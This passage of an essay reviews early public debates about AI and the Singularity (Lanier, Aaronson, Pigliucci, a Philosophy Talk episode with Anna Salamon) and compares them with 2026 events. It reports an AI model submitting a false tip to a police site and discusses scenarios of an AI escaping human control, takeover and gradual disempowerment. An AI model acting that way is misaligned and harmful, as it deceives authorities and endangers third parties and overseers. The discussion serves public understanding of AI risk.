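Viewers wrote a good deal about Lanier's laugh. *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off* (2009), a post on an unrelated blog, recommended the video as an example of awkward, nervous "nerd" laughter. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought laughter was Lanier's main means of persuasion. Another, who had met Lanier more than a decade earlier, thought he was laughing out of frustrated politeness after realising that he and Yudkowsky shared no premises. None of these interpretations is relevant to whether AI makes people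 irresponsible.

A few viewers thought Lanier had won. One told Yudkowsky, "Person to person - you lost", and was surprised and worried that all the other comments took the same side. Yudkowsky had said he was a little too reluctant to interrupt, which this viewer regarded as an excuse. Another viewer said that Yudkowsky fell apart when things didn't fit into neat logical categories, and that he lacked the mathematics to build an AI. The remark about categories fairly describes the conversation, but the one about mathematics is personal, like the complaints about Lanier's laugh.

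Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, gave the most careful defence of Lanier, although he had at first thought that Lanier was talking nonsense. He suggested that Lanier saw consciousness as different in kind from a puzzling object such as ball lightning, which probably obeys ordinary physical laws. Consciousness is what perceives objects, so asking for the same kind of explanation may be a mistake. Alexander illustrated the difference with prime numbers. Mathematicians conjecture that every whole number above five is the sum of three primes, so if you can't find three that add up to 20,145, you should still bet that they exist. But you don't need to search to know that North Dakota isn't the sum of three primes, because it isn't a number.

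Alexander wasn't sure he agreed with the argument, which would at most put consciousness beyond the reach of science. An observer can test whether a machine plans well without taking a view of its inner life. Alexander guessed that Lanier often said "intelligent" when he meant "conscious", which would make some of Lanier's strangest remarks quite sensible. There was no moderator to ask Lanier which he meant, so viewers had to work it out afterwards.

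One commenter asked why nobody had changed their mind, including the people watching. The question came from Hanson's work on a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. Aumann proved that if two rational people start with the same beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on, their estimates must be equal. Another commenter said Lanier couldn't change his mind because giving up his view of human beings "would hurt too much". This commenter was diagnosing Lanier's psychology, which Yudkowsky objected to when Horgan did it to him.

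#### The second round, and who answers for a machine now

The quarrel resumed in 2021, this time between Alexander and Glen Weyl, an economist who often writes with Lanier. Weyl criticised technocrats who design systems for other people without listening to them, and he counted Alexander's circle among them. He wanted technology that extends human ability, which Steve Jobs had called a bicycle for the mind. Alexander replied in effect that he wanted the same thing. When they discussed how to tell such technology from the kind that replaces people, Weyl named designers he admired. Engelbart, Alan Kay and Terry Winograd were on both his list and one that Lanier had published in 2010. A LessWrong reader complained that a list of names did not provide a criterion.

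Another member proposed a test for cybernetic totalism. He gave people one point each for believing in a coming Singularity, for thinking that skill with technology makes them better judges of reality than others, and for spending at least half their working time on AI. He subtracted a point for building tools that extend human intellect. Anyone with two points counted as a cybernetic totalist. Kurzweil scored three, Yudkowsky zero or one, and Alexander at most zero. The test is half a joke, and its author admitted bias, but it shows that little of Lanier's complaint holds up when someone tries to say exactly whom it describes. A more useful test would be whether an identifiable person makes the decision and is accountable for the result.

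That question is now practical. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Nobody at the company had intended this, but the police still faulted people, calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which is not law, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

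Lanier anticipated this concern, but he was wrong about the remedy. People can call machines autonomous and still hold someone liable for what the machines do. The draft assumes that a model can do things nobody chose, and it still assigns the cost to the model's maker.

### Aaronson on how far off AI is

The August 2009 dialogue with Aaronson was friendlier. About half of it concerned the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologised if the two had agreed too much. Their main disagreement about AI was how long it would take.

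Aaronson had already given his reasons on his blog in *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's book. If forced at gunpoint to guess, he wrote, he would say that human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with some potential for surprises along the way. His most important reason came from his own field, where theorists can often state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that someone has to answer first, and AI seemed to him to have a great many of these. He had also worked on AI himself. At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass as human and obey Asimov's laws of robotics, but he got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. Later he programmed football-playing robots at Cornell and learned a lot about how to pass a ball, but little about intelligence.

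Aaronson added that the further away a goal is, the more likely we are to discover that it was the wrong goal. Michael Vassar pointed out in the comments that this is hard to reconcile with the estimate. He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia. If Aaronson's principle holds, researchers would probably abandon or redefine human-level AI long before a thousand years had passed.

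Another of his reasons was the Doomsday Argument, which says roughly that if you are a typical human, you are unlikely to be among the very first of an enormous number, so humanity may not last much longer. That is an odd conclusion to use against people who worry about extinction. A LessWrong commenter replied that the argument might limit how long people like us will be around but isn't evidence against a transformation in the near future.

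Yudkowsky replied to the post that Aaronson had confused ignorance with knowledge. He argued that people who don't know how to build something feel that it is very hard, and mistake that feeling for evidence about when it will be built. His example was atomic energy, which looked fifty years off or impossible both when it was a hundred years off and when it was five.

Someone who took this seriously might spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude, giving a wait of 10 to 100 years the same chance as a wait of 100 to 1,000. They would give AI a 50% chance of arriving within a century and about a 15% chance within twenty years. They would be very unsure when AI will arrive but would still have good reason to prepare. The reply's weakness is that ignorance alone doesn't settle where the range should begin or end. In 2009, many computer scientists would have found it quite reasonable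 to start the range at 100 years.

#### What computers would not do in twenty years

A commenter called null objected to the figure of a thousand years, which Aaronson had apparently mentioned in the dialogue. Null asked what human intelligence does that computers were unlikely to do in the next twenty years. Aaronson answered, "Write your comment". The joke was also a testable prediction, and language models could write comments like null's well before 2029.

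Null also wrote that SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, had become a billion times faster in fifteen years, so a problem that would once have taken a thousand years took thirty seconds. His arithmetic is right, since a thousand years is about 32 billion seconds. The example showed that work that would take a thousand years at today's speed may be finished much sooner, though it didn't show that AI was near.

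Other readers named different barriers. Stas, a chess enthusiast, thought that computers could not find short proofs for particular hard problems. He gave chess positions in which a person sees at once that a fortress will hold, while a program searches in vain. Bram Cohen, a programmer, wrote that in his engineering work the right answer had always been a specific set of hand-tuned techniques, never a general system. A reader called Job argued that even a super AI would have to test its ideas in the real world, which would slow it so much that an estimate of thousands of years seemed too low.

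Vladimir Levin thought that planning for the Singularity was silly, but he described what would change his mind. If his car could drive him downtown in rush hour within ten years, past pedestrians and cyclists, the Singularity might be closer than it looked. He wanted a commercial product, not a demonstration. When someone objected that he was asking for more than people can manage, he said he only wanted to close his eyes and have the car drive as well as he did.

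Most of this has happened, though it took longer than ten years. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million miles, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They can't yet handle everything a driver encounters in daily life, as Levin demanded. California barred them from its freeways on 11 November after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

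In early November 2026, an AI system passed Stas's barrier in Aaronson's own field. The startup Physical Superintelligence used its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question can't, on most random inputs, get by with exponentially fewer reads of its data than an ordinary computer. The system found the proof on the third day, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that a proof checker had certified the result and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

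This was the sort of problem he had used to explain his pessimism, one that people could state perfectly but had no idea how to solve. An AI system solved it seventeen years after the dialogue. Cohen's view has also held up poorly, since the systems that succeeded rely far more on general training than on hand-tuned techniques. The result doesn't test Job's objection, because mathematicians don't need a laboratory. That objection is still one of the better reasons to expect AI to transform medicine or engineering more slowly than mathematics.

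A remarkable proof does not amount to human-level AI, and forecasters who study the question still disagree with the most excited headlines. In April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median answer of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, assuming this happens this century. Even the experts' date is only 41 years after the dialogue. Yudkowsky had the better of this exchange, mainly because he did not treat ignorance about when AI would arrive as a reason to think it was far off.

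#### Slow motion and the basement

Aaronson also doubted that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. In the theory of computation, every machine above a fairly low threshold can simulate every other one, given enough time and memory. He suggested in *The Singularity Is Far* that the same might be true of minds. In that case, a person who thought ten thousand times faster than we do would be very impressive, but we could still follow events by playing them back in extreme slow motion.

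Replaying one hour of such a mind's thinking would take more than a year. A person could also carry out every step of a simulation without understanding why any of them worked, just as a clerk can follow a tax form without knowing the purpose of the tax. The argument is useful against claims that such minds would be unknowable gods. It does little to reduce concern about risk, because people would have to deal with the machine at its own speed.

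Aaronson's other objection was to the institute's plans. Yudkowsky imagined a handful of people, nine in the version that viewers discussed, working out Friendly AI by themselves in a basement. Aaronson pointed out that science doesn't advance like that. A LessWrong commenter agreed, adding that mathematical progress is a global effort, so an isolated group would probably fail if the problem needs much understanding that nobody has yet. Such a group might succeed only if other people had already done most of the mathematics.

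The Aaronson–Ambainis proof fits this pattern. A startup found the proof in days, but the startup used a model that a large company had built and trained on the published work of generations of mathematicians. The leading AI companies also depend on methods that researchers elsewhere published.

Aaronson's objection doesn't address Yudkowsky's reason for wanting isolation. In 2016 Yudkowsky told Horgan that, if he ruled the world, he would set up a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers could work together without each publication bringing the end of the world closer. So he accepted that the work needed many good people, but feared that open science would help anyone trying to build a dangerous AI. Secrecy deprives a project of outside critics, who are most valuable when a mistake can't be undone. Aaronson was right about how discoveries happen, but it is still hard to decide what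 researchers should keep to themselves.

#### A polite conversation, and two verdicts

On LessWrong, viewers found the dialogue "a little bland". One said that Yudkowsky had repeated familiar arguments while Aaronson was on the defensive, and another said that Aaronson preferred to find points of agreement. On Aaronson's blog, a reader admired his "Obama-like conduct", while Levin called Yudkowsky pushy and condescending and wrote that one could sympathise with the bullies who must have beaten him up as a boy.

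Aaronson asked for no more insults. He said Yudkowsky's certainty had sometimes bothered him too, but he deeply disliked ignoring a person's argument because the person sounded like a snotty, know-it-all child. People had often ignored his own arguments for that reason. He said that you or I would probably sound just as exasperated explaining evolution to a creationist. He also thought it would be sensible for anyone who believed the Singularity was near, and that our actions could affect it, to become obsessed with it. Levin apologised for the harshness of his comment but didn't change his mind about the subject.

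The two men talked in public again in 2023, in a podcast round table on AI safety. Aaronson posted a transcript. The third guest, the psychologist Gary Marcus, thought extinction unlikely but worried about the mayhem that uncontrolled machines might cause. By then a sceptic could appear on a programme with Yudkowsky and spend the time discussing which dangers were real.

### Pigliucci and the photosynthesis analogy

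Pigliucci, a professor with three doctorates, was a critic of transhumanism when he spoke with Yudkowsky in 2010. Yudkowsky opened by separating the three meanings of "singularity", which cleared up the confusion that had spoiled his hour-long dialogue with Horgan, but a different confusion arose.

Pigliucci argued that simulating a process is not the same as carrying it out. A computer can model every chemical step of photosynthesis without producing any sugar. Similarly, a computer that simulates a brain might not have a mind. The only minds we know of belong to living things made largely of carbon compounds, and he thought the material might matter.

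Yudkowsky replied that a machine that can solve problems across a wide enough range of subjects is intelligent, because that is what the word means. The analogy with sugar fails for intelligence because intelligence produces answers and plans. A proof found by a simulated mathematician is a real proof, whereas a description of sugar won't sweeten tea. The analogy could still hold for consciousness, since nobody knows whether consciousness is more like the sugar or the proof.

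Viewers on LessWrong noticed that Pigliucci kept repeating the analogy with consciousness in mind, while Yudkowsky kept explaining why it didn't work for intelligence. One viewer wished that Yudkowsky had forced Pigliucci to separate the two. Another suggested that intelligence is fairly easy to test by setting problems, whereas a test for consciousness would first need a theory of consciousness. Several were ruder, and one said that his head still ached.

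The commenters also tried to make a better case for carbon than Pigliucci had. One imagined that some organic molecules might use a kind of computation that silicon can't, making a silicon brain enormously slower. He called this idea feeble but not totally ridiculous, noting that scientists had discovered quantum computing only recently. A second commenter replied that the material would then be an engineering problem, because a silicon computer as big as the universe could in principle still simulate Pigliucci, with all his inputs and outputs.

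Pigliucci also thought an advanced AI might look at its goals from the outside and decide to change them. Yudkowsky's institute had answered this idea in 2001 with the example of a car-painting robot, which would judge any new goal by the one it already has.

The dialogue seems less muddled when one considers its subject. MIRI announced the transcript as a discussion of whether a technological singularity is plausible, but its index of transcripts lists the conversation under consciousness and uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer. Anyone considering uploading has good reason to ask whether the copy will feel anything, and Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence doesn't answer that question. Someone worried about a machine that takes all the resources can ignore it, because the machine would be equally dangerous if it were not conscious.

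Other critics also conflated these subjects. Lanier had done so in 2008, and *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008) summarised an article Horgan wrote that year for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as arguing that consciousness was too hard to recreate in a computer any time soon. Silicon machines prove theorems in 2026, which has removed the doubt about intelligence, but the doubt about consciousness remains, and Pigliucci may yet turn out to be right about that.

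The hour-long dialogue did not persuade Pigliucci. In January 2013, he still called the Singularity and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience" in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (Pigliucci, 2013). But he took two LessWrong essays on morality seriously enough to write about them, and he joked that some of his own collaborators were fans of the site.

### What an hour on screen rewarded

The videos gave viewers a good sense of what the speakers were like. Econlib (2009) recommended a video dialogue between Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen to anyone curious about how it felt to argue with either of them. The statistician Andrew Gelman recorded one with Yudkowsky in 2009. In *My bloggingheads conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009), he called it fun and compared their skin and hair, and the only comment on the post is about the lighting.

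Viewers also disagreed about Yudkowsky's manner. He thought he had been too reluctant to interrupt Lanier, and several people admired his patience. But when he later talked to the writer Will Wilkinson, a viewer urged him to be aggressive with a future guest, as he had been with "that AI researcher with the dreads". One commenter hadn't watched the Lanier dialogue because his dial-up connection was too slow. He doubted he would have watched it on a faster one, since he thought video and audio distract people from the argument.

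The format favored speakers with short, ready answers, which suited Yudkowsky after years of writing posts. It suited critics less, because their better objections depended on distinctions that took time to explain. Lanier's point about blame is clear in two printed sentences but got lost in 84 minutes of talk. Pigliucci could have set out his case for uploads in a page. People were disappointed when the speakers agreed. After the Aaronson dialogue, one LessWrong reader suggested that each speaker choose the subject on which the other was most likely to persuade him, but no producer seems to have tried this.

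For years, checking what anyone had argued in these dialogues was slow. MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced a transcript of the Pigliucci dialogue, typed by volunteers, in January 2013. A second *New Transcript* (2013) announced Aaronson's in May, almost four years after the recording. MIRI lists no transcript for Horgan or Lanier, so anyone who wants to judge whether Lanier really had no argument still has to watch the recording.

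## Radio, podcasts and questions from live audiences

Speakers on Bloggingheads mostly questioned each other, but radio hosts and podcasters had to ask questions for listeners who might never have heard of the Singularity. On a few shows, the listeners asked their own. The fullest record comes from *Philosophy Talk*, a public radio programme that the Stanford philosophers John Perry and Ken Taylor hosted. They recorded one episode with Anna Salamon, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, before an audience at the Marsh, a theatre in Berkeley. Philosophy Talk's *Turbo-Charging the Mind* (2012) dates the first broadcast to 30 December 2012 and a repeat to June 2015.

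MIRI's *Philosophy Talk*, a transcript by two volunteers, includes the jokes, interruptions and laughter. After some banter between the hosts, a reporter played clips from *I, Robot*, *The Matrix* and *Star Wars*, so listeners heard about films before any argument, the order Yudkowsky had tried to avoid. Michael Anissimov, also of the institute, objected that films give robots human emotions and that the machines in *The Matrix* are too slow. But he also called smarter machines exciting and thought designers could leave out the parts of the mind that make people nasty. Listeners had not yet heard that his institute was worried about extinction.

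Salamon then said she had come to the subject as a graduate student, when she had a spare thousand dollars and tried to work out where it would save the most lives. She expected the answer to be aid to Africa and was surprised to conclude that it was reducing the risk from future technology.

Five people came to the microphone. Each asked one question, and only one spoke again, because Perry asked him something. The hosts also reworded questions. Naomi, from El Cerrito, asked whether it would be ethical to measure intelligence in people once we can measure it in machines. Taylor said he would take this "in a slightly different direction" and asked about people who merge with machines instead, so her question went unanswered. Salamon replied that such people would become obsolete too, since nobody builds a better aeroplane by grafting an engine onto a bird.

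Scott, from Oakland, asked how a machine with a fixed goal could outcompete one that sets its goals flexibly. Salamon said that a machine can keep its final goal and still change the smaller goals that serve it. If its goal is for its reward counter to reach a million, it can work out that falling off a cliff would smash the counter, so it doesn't need a built-in fear of heights.

Perry had raised a harder version of this a few minutes earlier. Salamon had used Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi refusing the murder pill. Perry agreed about Gandhi but said that institutions behave differently, since a government goes to war for one reason and, when that reason fails, declares success for another. Salamon didn't respond to this point. Developers don't write a final goal into a language model, so it may turn out more like Perry's government than like Gandhi.

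### Milk from the refrigerator

Perry opened the show by doubting that any machine was intelligent. A five-year-old can fetch milk from the refrigerator when asked, he said, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could not. The child has to understand the request, cross the room without tripping, open the refrigerator and recognise the milk. Perry said he would start to be impressed by a machine that could do the whole errand, or even "any of that".

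This objection is better than most because Perry said in advance what would count against it. Language models now understand the request easily. Progress on the physical part has been slower, although driverless taxis already navigate city streets.

Perry's point that the errand combines several abilities also explains why it is hard to do reliably. If a robot managed each of four stages 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would bring the milk about 81% of the time. With ten stages, the figure would fall to about 60%. Machines have passed the "any of that" part of the test, but a robot that does all of it dependably is much harder to build.

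Perry also said that fetching milk is trickier than chess. He was right about which is harder for machines, as household robots are still learning to navigate homes. Later in the show he asked what would be left for people once computers could write the symphonies and prove the theorems. Computers are now proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades without success.

### "You can't stop"

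When Salamon said that a carelessly built superintelligence could wipe out humanity and the rest of the biosphere, Taylor asked why anyone should start down that path. She replied that everyone was already on it. With six billion people and a huge world economy, she said, hardware and algorithms were improving every day. "You can't stop," she said, and the audience laughed when she added that if you did, there would be a global depression and a lot of people would die.

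Taylor had asked about building superintelligent machines, but Salamon defended technology in general, as if he wanted to halt all of it. A ban on one kind of research need not cause a depression. Her stronger point was that ordinary business keeps making the dangerous research easier, so a ban would become harder to enforce each year as chips got cheaper and methods improved.

Her reply fitted the institute's strategy at the time. In an October 2013 discussion that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said civilisation wasn't handling the problem of making AI friendly and he didn't expect that to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it", which meant finding people to work on the theoretical problems and raising money to pay them.

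MIRI now argues for halting dangerous advances in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), whose four lead writers all work at MIRI, sets out a treaty that would do this until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe. According to MIRI's *New Report*, the treaty would mainly limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research.

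Several of Salamon's premises have changed since 2012. She thought AI was probably not close, but MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the institute would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. She expected safety work to be further along by the time it mattered, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The most capable systems now come from large training runs on specialised chips, and inspectors could find such runs more easily than a few programmers in a basement.

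Her point about steady improvement still applies to the treaty. Suppose better methods made training three times as efficient each year. After three years, a developer who kept within a fixed limit on computing could do what had once taken 27 times as much. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore become less effective over time, which is a good reason to restrict research as well. But restrictions on research are much harder to enforce, since people can develop new methods without a data centre. Some readers on LessWrong worried that the plan had no way to end the restrictions, and a defender pointed out that it would set up an international body with the power to revise the rules.

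The institute also takes this argument to a far larger audience. Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller in September 2025, and a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress the following January, according to a post of the same title on the book's first anniversary (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was due to debate Dean Ball at Yale on the question "Should superintelligence be banned?", but Ball's journey was delayed, so the organisers held a fireside chat without him (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026). When Bourgon appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, one topic was whether resignation is itself part of the danger, which is close to what Taylor might have said to Salamon.

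By September 2026, others were calling for a halt or a slowdown. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. World leaders at the United Nations called for the AI race to be reined in. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical solutions.

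Taylor's question, which seems to have been spontaneous, anticipated a later concern. The institute that told him governments could not stop has spent the last few years trying to persuade them to, though it is still unknown whether they can.

### Who profits from an arms race

Taylor's other large worry was rivalry. Nuclear technology appeared during a war, long before anyone used it to make electricity, and he thought superhuman AI would also arrive "in a context in which we make a mess out of everything". Salamon disagreed, arguing that people have good reason to solve the problem together. Somebody would have benefited if Germany had got the bomb first and taken over the world, but nobody would benefit if an AI escaped human control and killed everyone.

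Taylor replied that people are driven by the *belief* that they will profit, and that this belief is often false. The exchange, probably the best of the evening, lasted only a few seconds before the hosts took the last question.

A simple example shows why both of them had a point. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to win a race worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. The chance of a disaster that ruins both is 20% if both race, 15% if one drops out, and zero if both do. When both race, each can expect to gain 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 40, before subtracting the harm from a disaster. A rival that stops alone gives up this 40 to cut the risk by five percentage points, which is worthwhile only if it counts the disaster as a loss of more than 800. If both stop, each gives up 40 to remove the full 20-point risk, which is worthwhile if it counts the disaster as a loss of more than 200.

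When the loss is between 200 and 800, both rivals would gain from an agreement, as Salamon expected, and neither would stop without one. Taylor's point about belief also matters, because a rival that thinks its own work adds only one point of risk will race alone until the loss exceeds 4,000, however wrong that estimate is.

Salamon ended the interview on a more hopeful note. She said the world didn't need a coordinated global solution because only the first superintelligence had to be good, which "just requires that the winning team do it right". But this reasoning makes the problem worse, because if only the winner matters, each team that trusts itself more than the others has a reason to hurry. A LessWrong commenter had made a similar point nearly two years earlier in the comments on arundelo (2011), *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*. He counted the institute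 among the many organisations that wanted to be present at the birth of superintelligence, and said each understood the significance of getting there first.

In February 2018 MIRI published a transcript of Yudkowsky's conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, titled "Racing Toward the Brink". By then the AI race was a normal subject for a popular podcast. In September 2026 the Bangor Daily News, a local newspaper in Maine, ran the opinion piece *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026), whose title is close to what Salamon told Taylor. The same month, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments that the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses as a proposed slowdown.

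In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement supports Salamon's view that rivals can see a shared interest in avoiding disaster. It doesn't answer Taylor, because the United States and China can still race to build more capable AI, and a country that suspects its rival of racing needs a limit it can check. MIRI no longer believes that a good winner would be enough, and its treaty requires the kind of global coordination that Salamon thought unnecessary.

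### Bodies, slaves and the economy

Leah, a Stanford student, was first at the microphone. She argued that human goals depend on irrational things, such as where we were born and what we look like, and that we care about the bodies we live in. She didn't think anyone could separate intelligence from these things, and she saw no point in a purely rational machine.

Salamon split the question in two. She thought a powerful machine could exist without this accumulation of culture, but agreed with Leah that it would have nowhere near as much value. Her reply was honest and to the point, although she gave no argument for the first claim, which is the one the case for AI risk depends on. Since then, language models without bodies have learned to write programs and prove theorems. However, they absorbed a great deal of culture from their training text, so Leah was partly right.

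Derek, from Piedmont, brought up Jean-Paul Sartre's view that people are free because nobody made them for a purpose. He said that engineers would make an AI for a purpose and that it might feel indebted to its creator, and he asked whether that would be a new form of slavery. Perry asked whether it would still be wrong if the machines weren't conscious. Derek said he had trouble separating consciousness from intelligence. Salamon thought that intelligent machines without consciousness might be a good thing, and she gave evolution and the economy as examples of powerful processes that nobody thinks are conscious. She said that AI rights might be a serious issue, but a much smaller one than the risk of extinction.

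That answers Derek's question for unconscious machines but not for conscious ones. An engineer might build a conscious machine that enjoys serving, and it isn't obvious whether its contentment would make the arrangement better or more disturbing. Researchers now study AI welfare, meaning whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that deserve moral concern, and Clearer Thinking has asked Chalmers how conscious current models are. Derek's objection anticipated this work. Salamon had a reasonable argument for putting the problem second, since an extinct humanity can't treat anyone well, but that argument doesn't solve it.

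The last questioner, Barbara, said that people were putting their intelligence into servers, Facebook, Twitter and digital libraries every day, and wondered whether that vast machine might itself become intelligent. The hosts discussed this before Perry asked Salamon whether it worried her. She said that the global economy can be thought of as a kind of optimiser, a process that pushes the world towards certain outcomes, and that it doesn't always push in directions we'd like. But she added that it moves much more slowly than a superintelligence would.

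Speed is a real difference, because a slow process gives people time to notice that something is going wrong. But that time only helps if they can change course, and half an hour earlier Salamon had named the economy as the thing nobody could stop. The difference would also shrink if AI did more of the economy's work and sped up its decisions.

Barbara's question is still relevant in two ways. Companies used a great deal of the kind of writing she described to train language models, though it didn't wake up on its own. And some researchers now worry less about a sudden takeover than about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as institutions hand their work to AI. NonZero Newsletter (2025) lists this as the alternative scenario that the AI researcher David Krueger put to Robert Wright, the co-founder of Bloggingheads, in a conversation about Yudkowsky's book.

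### "A made-up number with thought behind it"

Halfway through the show, Perry asked Salamon for the odds of avoiding extinction, suggesting "1 in 10? 1 in a 100?" She said 40%. Taylor called that pretty optimistic, and Perry joked that he felt a lot better. Her answer still meant a 60% chance of extinction, but it was much more hopeful than the odds Perry had suggested.

Salamon admitted that the estimate sounded like a made-up number and "kind of is, but it's a made-up number with thought behind it". Nobody asked whether it meant the chance of surviving overall, including the possibility that nobody ever builds such a machine, or the chance of surviving once somebody does. The second would normally be lower.

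Taylor later returned to the 40% figure, which he suspected was too high. He suggested multiplying the chance that people can solve the technical problem by the chance that politics and economics will let them use the solution wisely. He thought the second chance was extremely low. If the two chances are equal, each has to be about 63% to give 40% overall. If the second is only 10%, the overall chance is 10% even if people are certain to solve the technical problem. Salamon asked him to repeat the question, and the audience laughed again.

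Her main answer was that the second factor needn't be so low, since the world would probably have a long time to prepare and only the winning team had to behave well. That meets Taylor's argument, but it requires one team to be wise instead of the whole world, and she gave no reason to think the winning team would be. She also said many of her colleagues would find 40% absurdly optimistic.

At the time, estimates like this didn't spread widely. The show's page describes the episode as being about combining human brains with computers and leaves out the estimate and the danger. The Future And You's *October 28, 2009 Episode* (2009) advertises Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of making a Friendly AI, but the notes don't give the figure, so anyone who wanted it had to listen to a half-hour interview. Danaylov (2012), in *Luke Muehlhauser*, likewise lists "our chances of surviving the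 technological singularity" among the topics of a 56-minute podcast and gives no number.

In April 2023 Yahoo Finance put one of these estimates in a headline: "Former OpenAI Researcher: There's a 50% Chance AI Ends in 'Catastrophe'". Kaste (2025) explained the term "p(doom)", the probability that superhuman AI wipes us out, to American public radio listeners in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. A number in a headline reaches far more people than one in the middle of a recording, and it usually appears without the speaker's warning that it is partly made up. Salamon gave the chance of survival, while p(doom) is the chance of disaster, so her 40% is a p(doom) of about 60%. A careless reader could easily compare her 40% with the 50% in the headline and think she was the less worried of the two.

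### How listeners could answer back

Earlier podcasts had covered much of this. On *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe* in September 2009, the interviewer asked Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, what stops a self-improving machine from turning against us, a question Taylor would keep asking three years later. When the interviewer spoke of constraining the machine, Vassar answered that "you never constrain a god". He meant that its makers should choose what it wants, because a machine that wants ice cream will never decide it prefers chocolate candy. Vassar agreed when the interviewer pointed out that the machine might make the ice cream out of human brains.

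The two men spent most of this exchange discovering that they shared a worry. Salamon's version, with Gandhi and the steering wheel, was much easier to follow, perhaps because Perry kept restating her points in plainer words to check that he had understood. The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *SGU Episode 218* (2009) lists a forum, an email address and a contact form, but listeners confused by Vassar's interview could use them only afterwards.

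*Skeptically Speaking*, a science radio show that aired live in Canada, invited questions in advance. It brought both guests back for the last minutes of a programme in August 2010, after their first debate about the Singularity caused a stir. In Weird Things' *and we're back on the air by popular demand…* (2010), one of them asked readers for questions and promised to try to answer them, "time permitting". He also planned to discuss whether the Singularity was the technology world's equivalent of the Rapture. Danaylov raised the "rapture of the nerds" with Muehlhauser in 2012, so Horgan's comparison with religion had become a standard question for hosts.

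In January 2011 Russ Roberts talked to Hanson for over 90 minutes on *EconTalk*. Roberts wasn't sure that a brain is only its physical parts, since as a religious person he could imagine something that nobody can observe. He also doubted that cheap robots would lower wages, because workers whose skills complement the robots might earn more.

Hanson answered both in his Overcoming Bias post *Roberts On Robots*. He argued that we know what brain cells are made of and how they interact locally, so a good enough model of the parts and their connections must behave as the brain does. On wages, he asked readers to imagine trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, all willing to work for a dollar an hour. Letting them in would lower wages to that level, and he thought ever cheaper robots would do the same for any task they could perform. Besides making these arguments, he questioned Roberts's expertise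 by comparing him to Tyler Cowen, who he thought disagreed with him about technology without knowing much about it.

One reader replied that wages hadn't fallen permanently when machines replaced muscle around 1900 or when computers replaced clerks in the 1980s. He expected voters to insist eventually on a share of what the robots produced. The disagreement depends on whether any work remains that robots can't do cheaply. While some does, the people who do it may earn more, as Roberts said, but Hanson's conclusion is much harder to avoid once robots can do everything. Other economists responded on their own blogs within days, and so did *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), which found little new in the interview but praised its account of past changes in growth. No other broadcast of the period seems to have drawn such a quick and detailed response.

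*Turbo-charging the Mind* (2012), a post on the *Philosophy Talk* blog, is about cyborgs and doesn't mention Salamon, so readers who hadn't heard the show couldn't learn from it what she was worried about. Its eleven comments are about coffee, affirmative action, a resolution to keep quiet in the new year, and whether calculators make people lazy. One, from after the 2015 repeat, mentions potentially "destructive" machinery.

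In January 2011, National Public Radio ran a story about the Singularity that opened with HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and listeners could comment on its site. People on LessWrong were embarrassed that the story's only quotation from Yudkowsky included the phrase "intergalactic civilization". A member called torekp thought the public should hear about more obvious threats first, such as mass unemployment. He tried to steer the discussion on NPR's site that way but reported having "no luck".

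## Long written critiques and interviews: the case for tool AI

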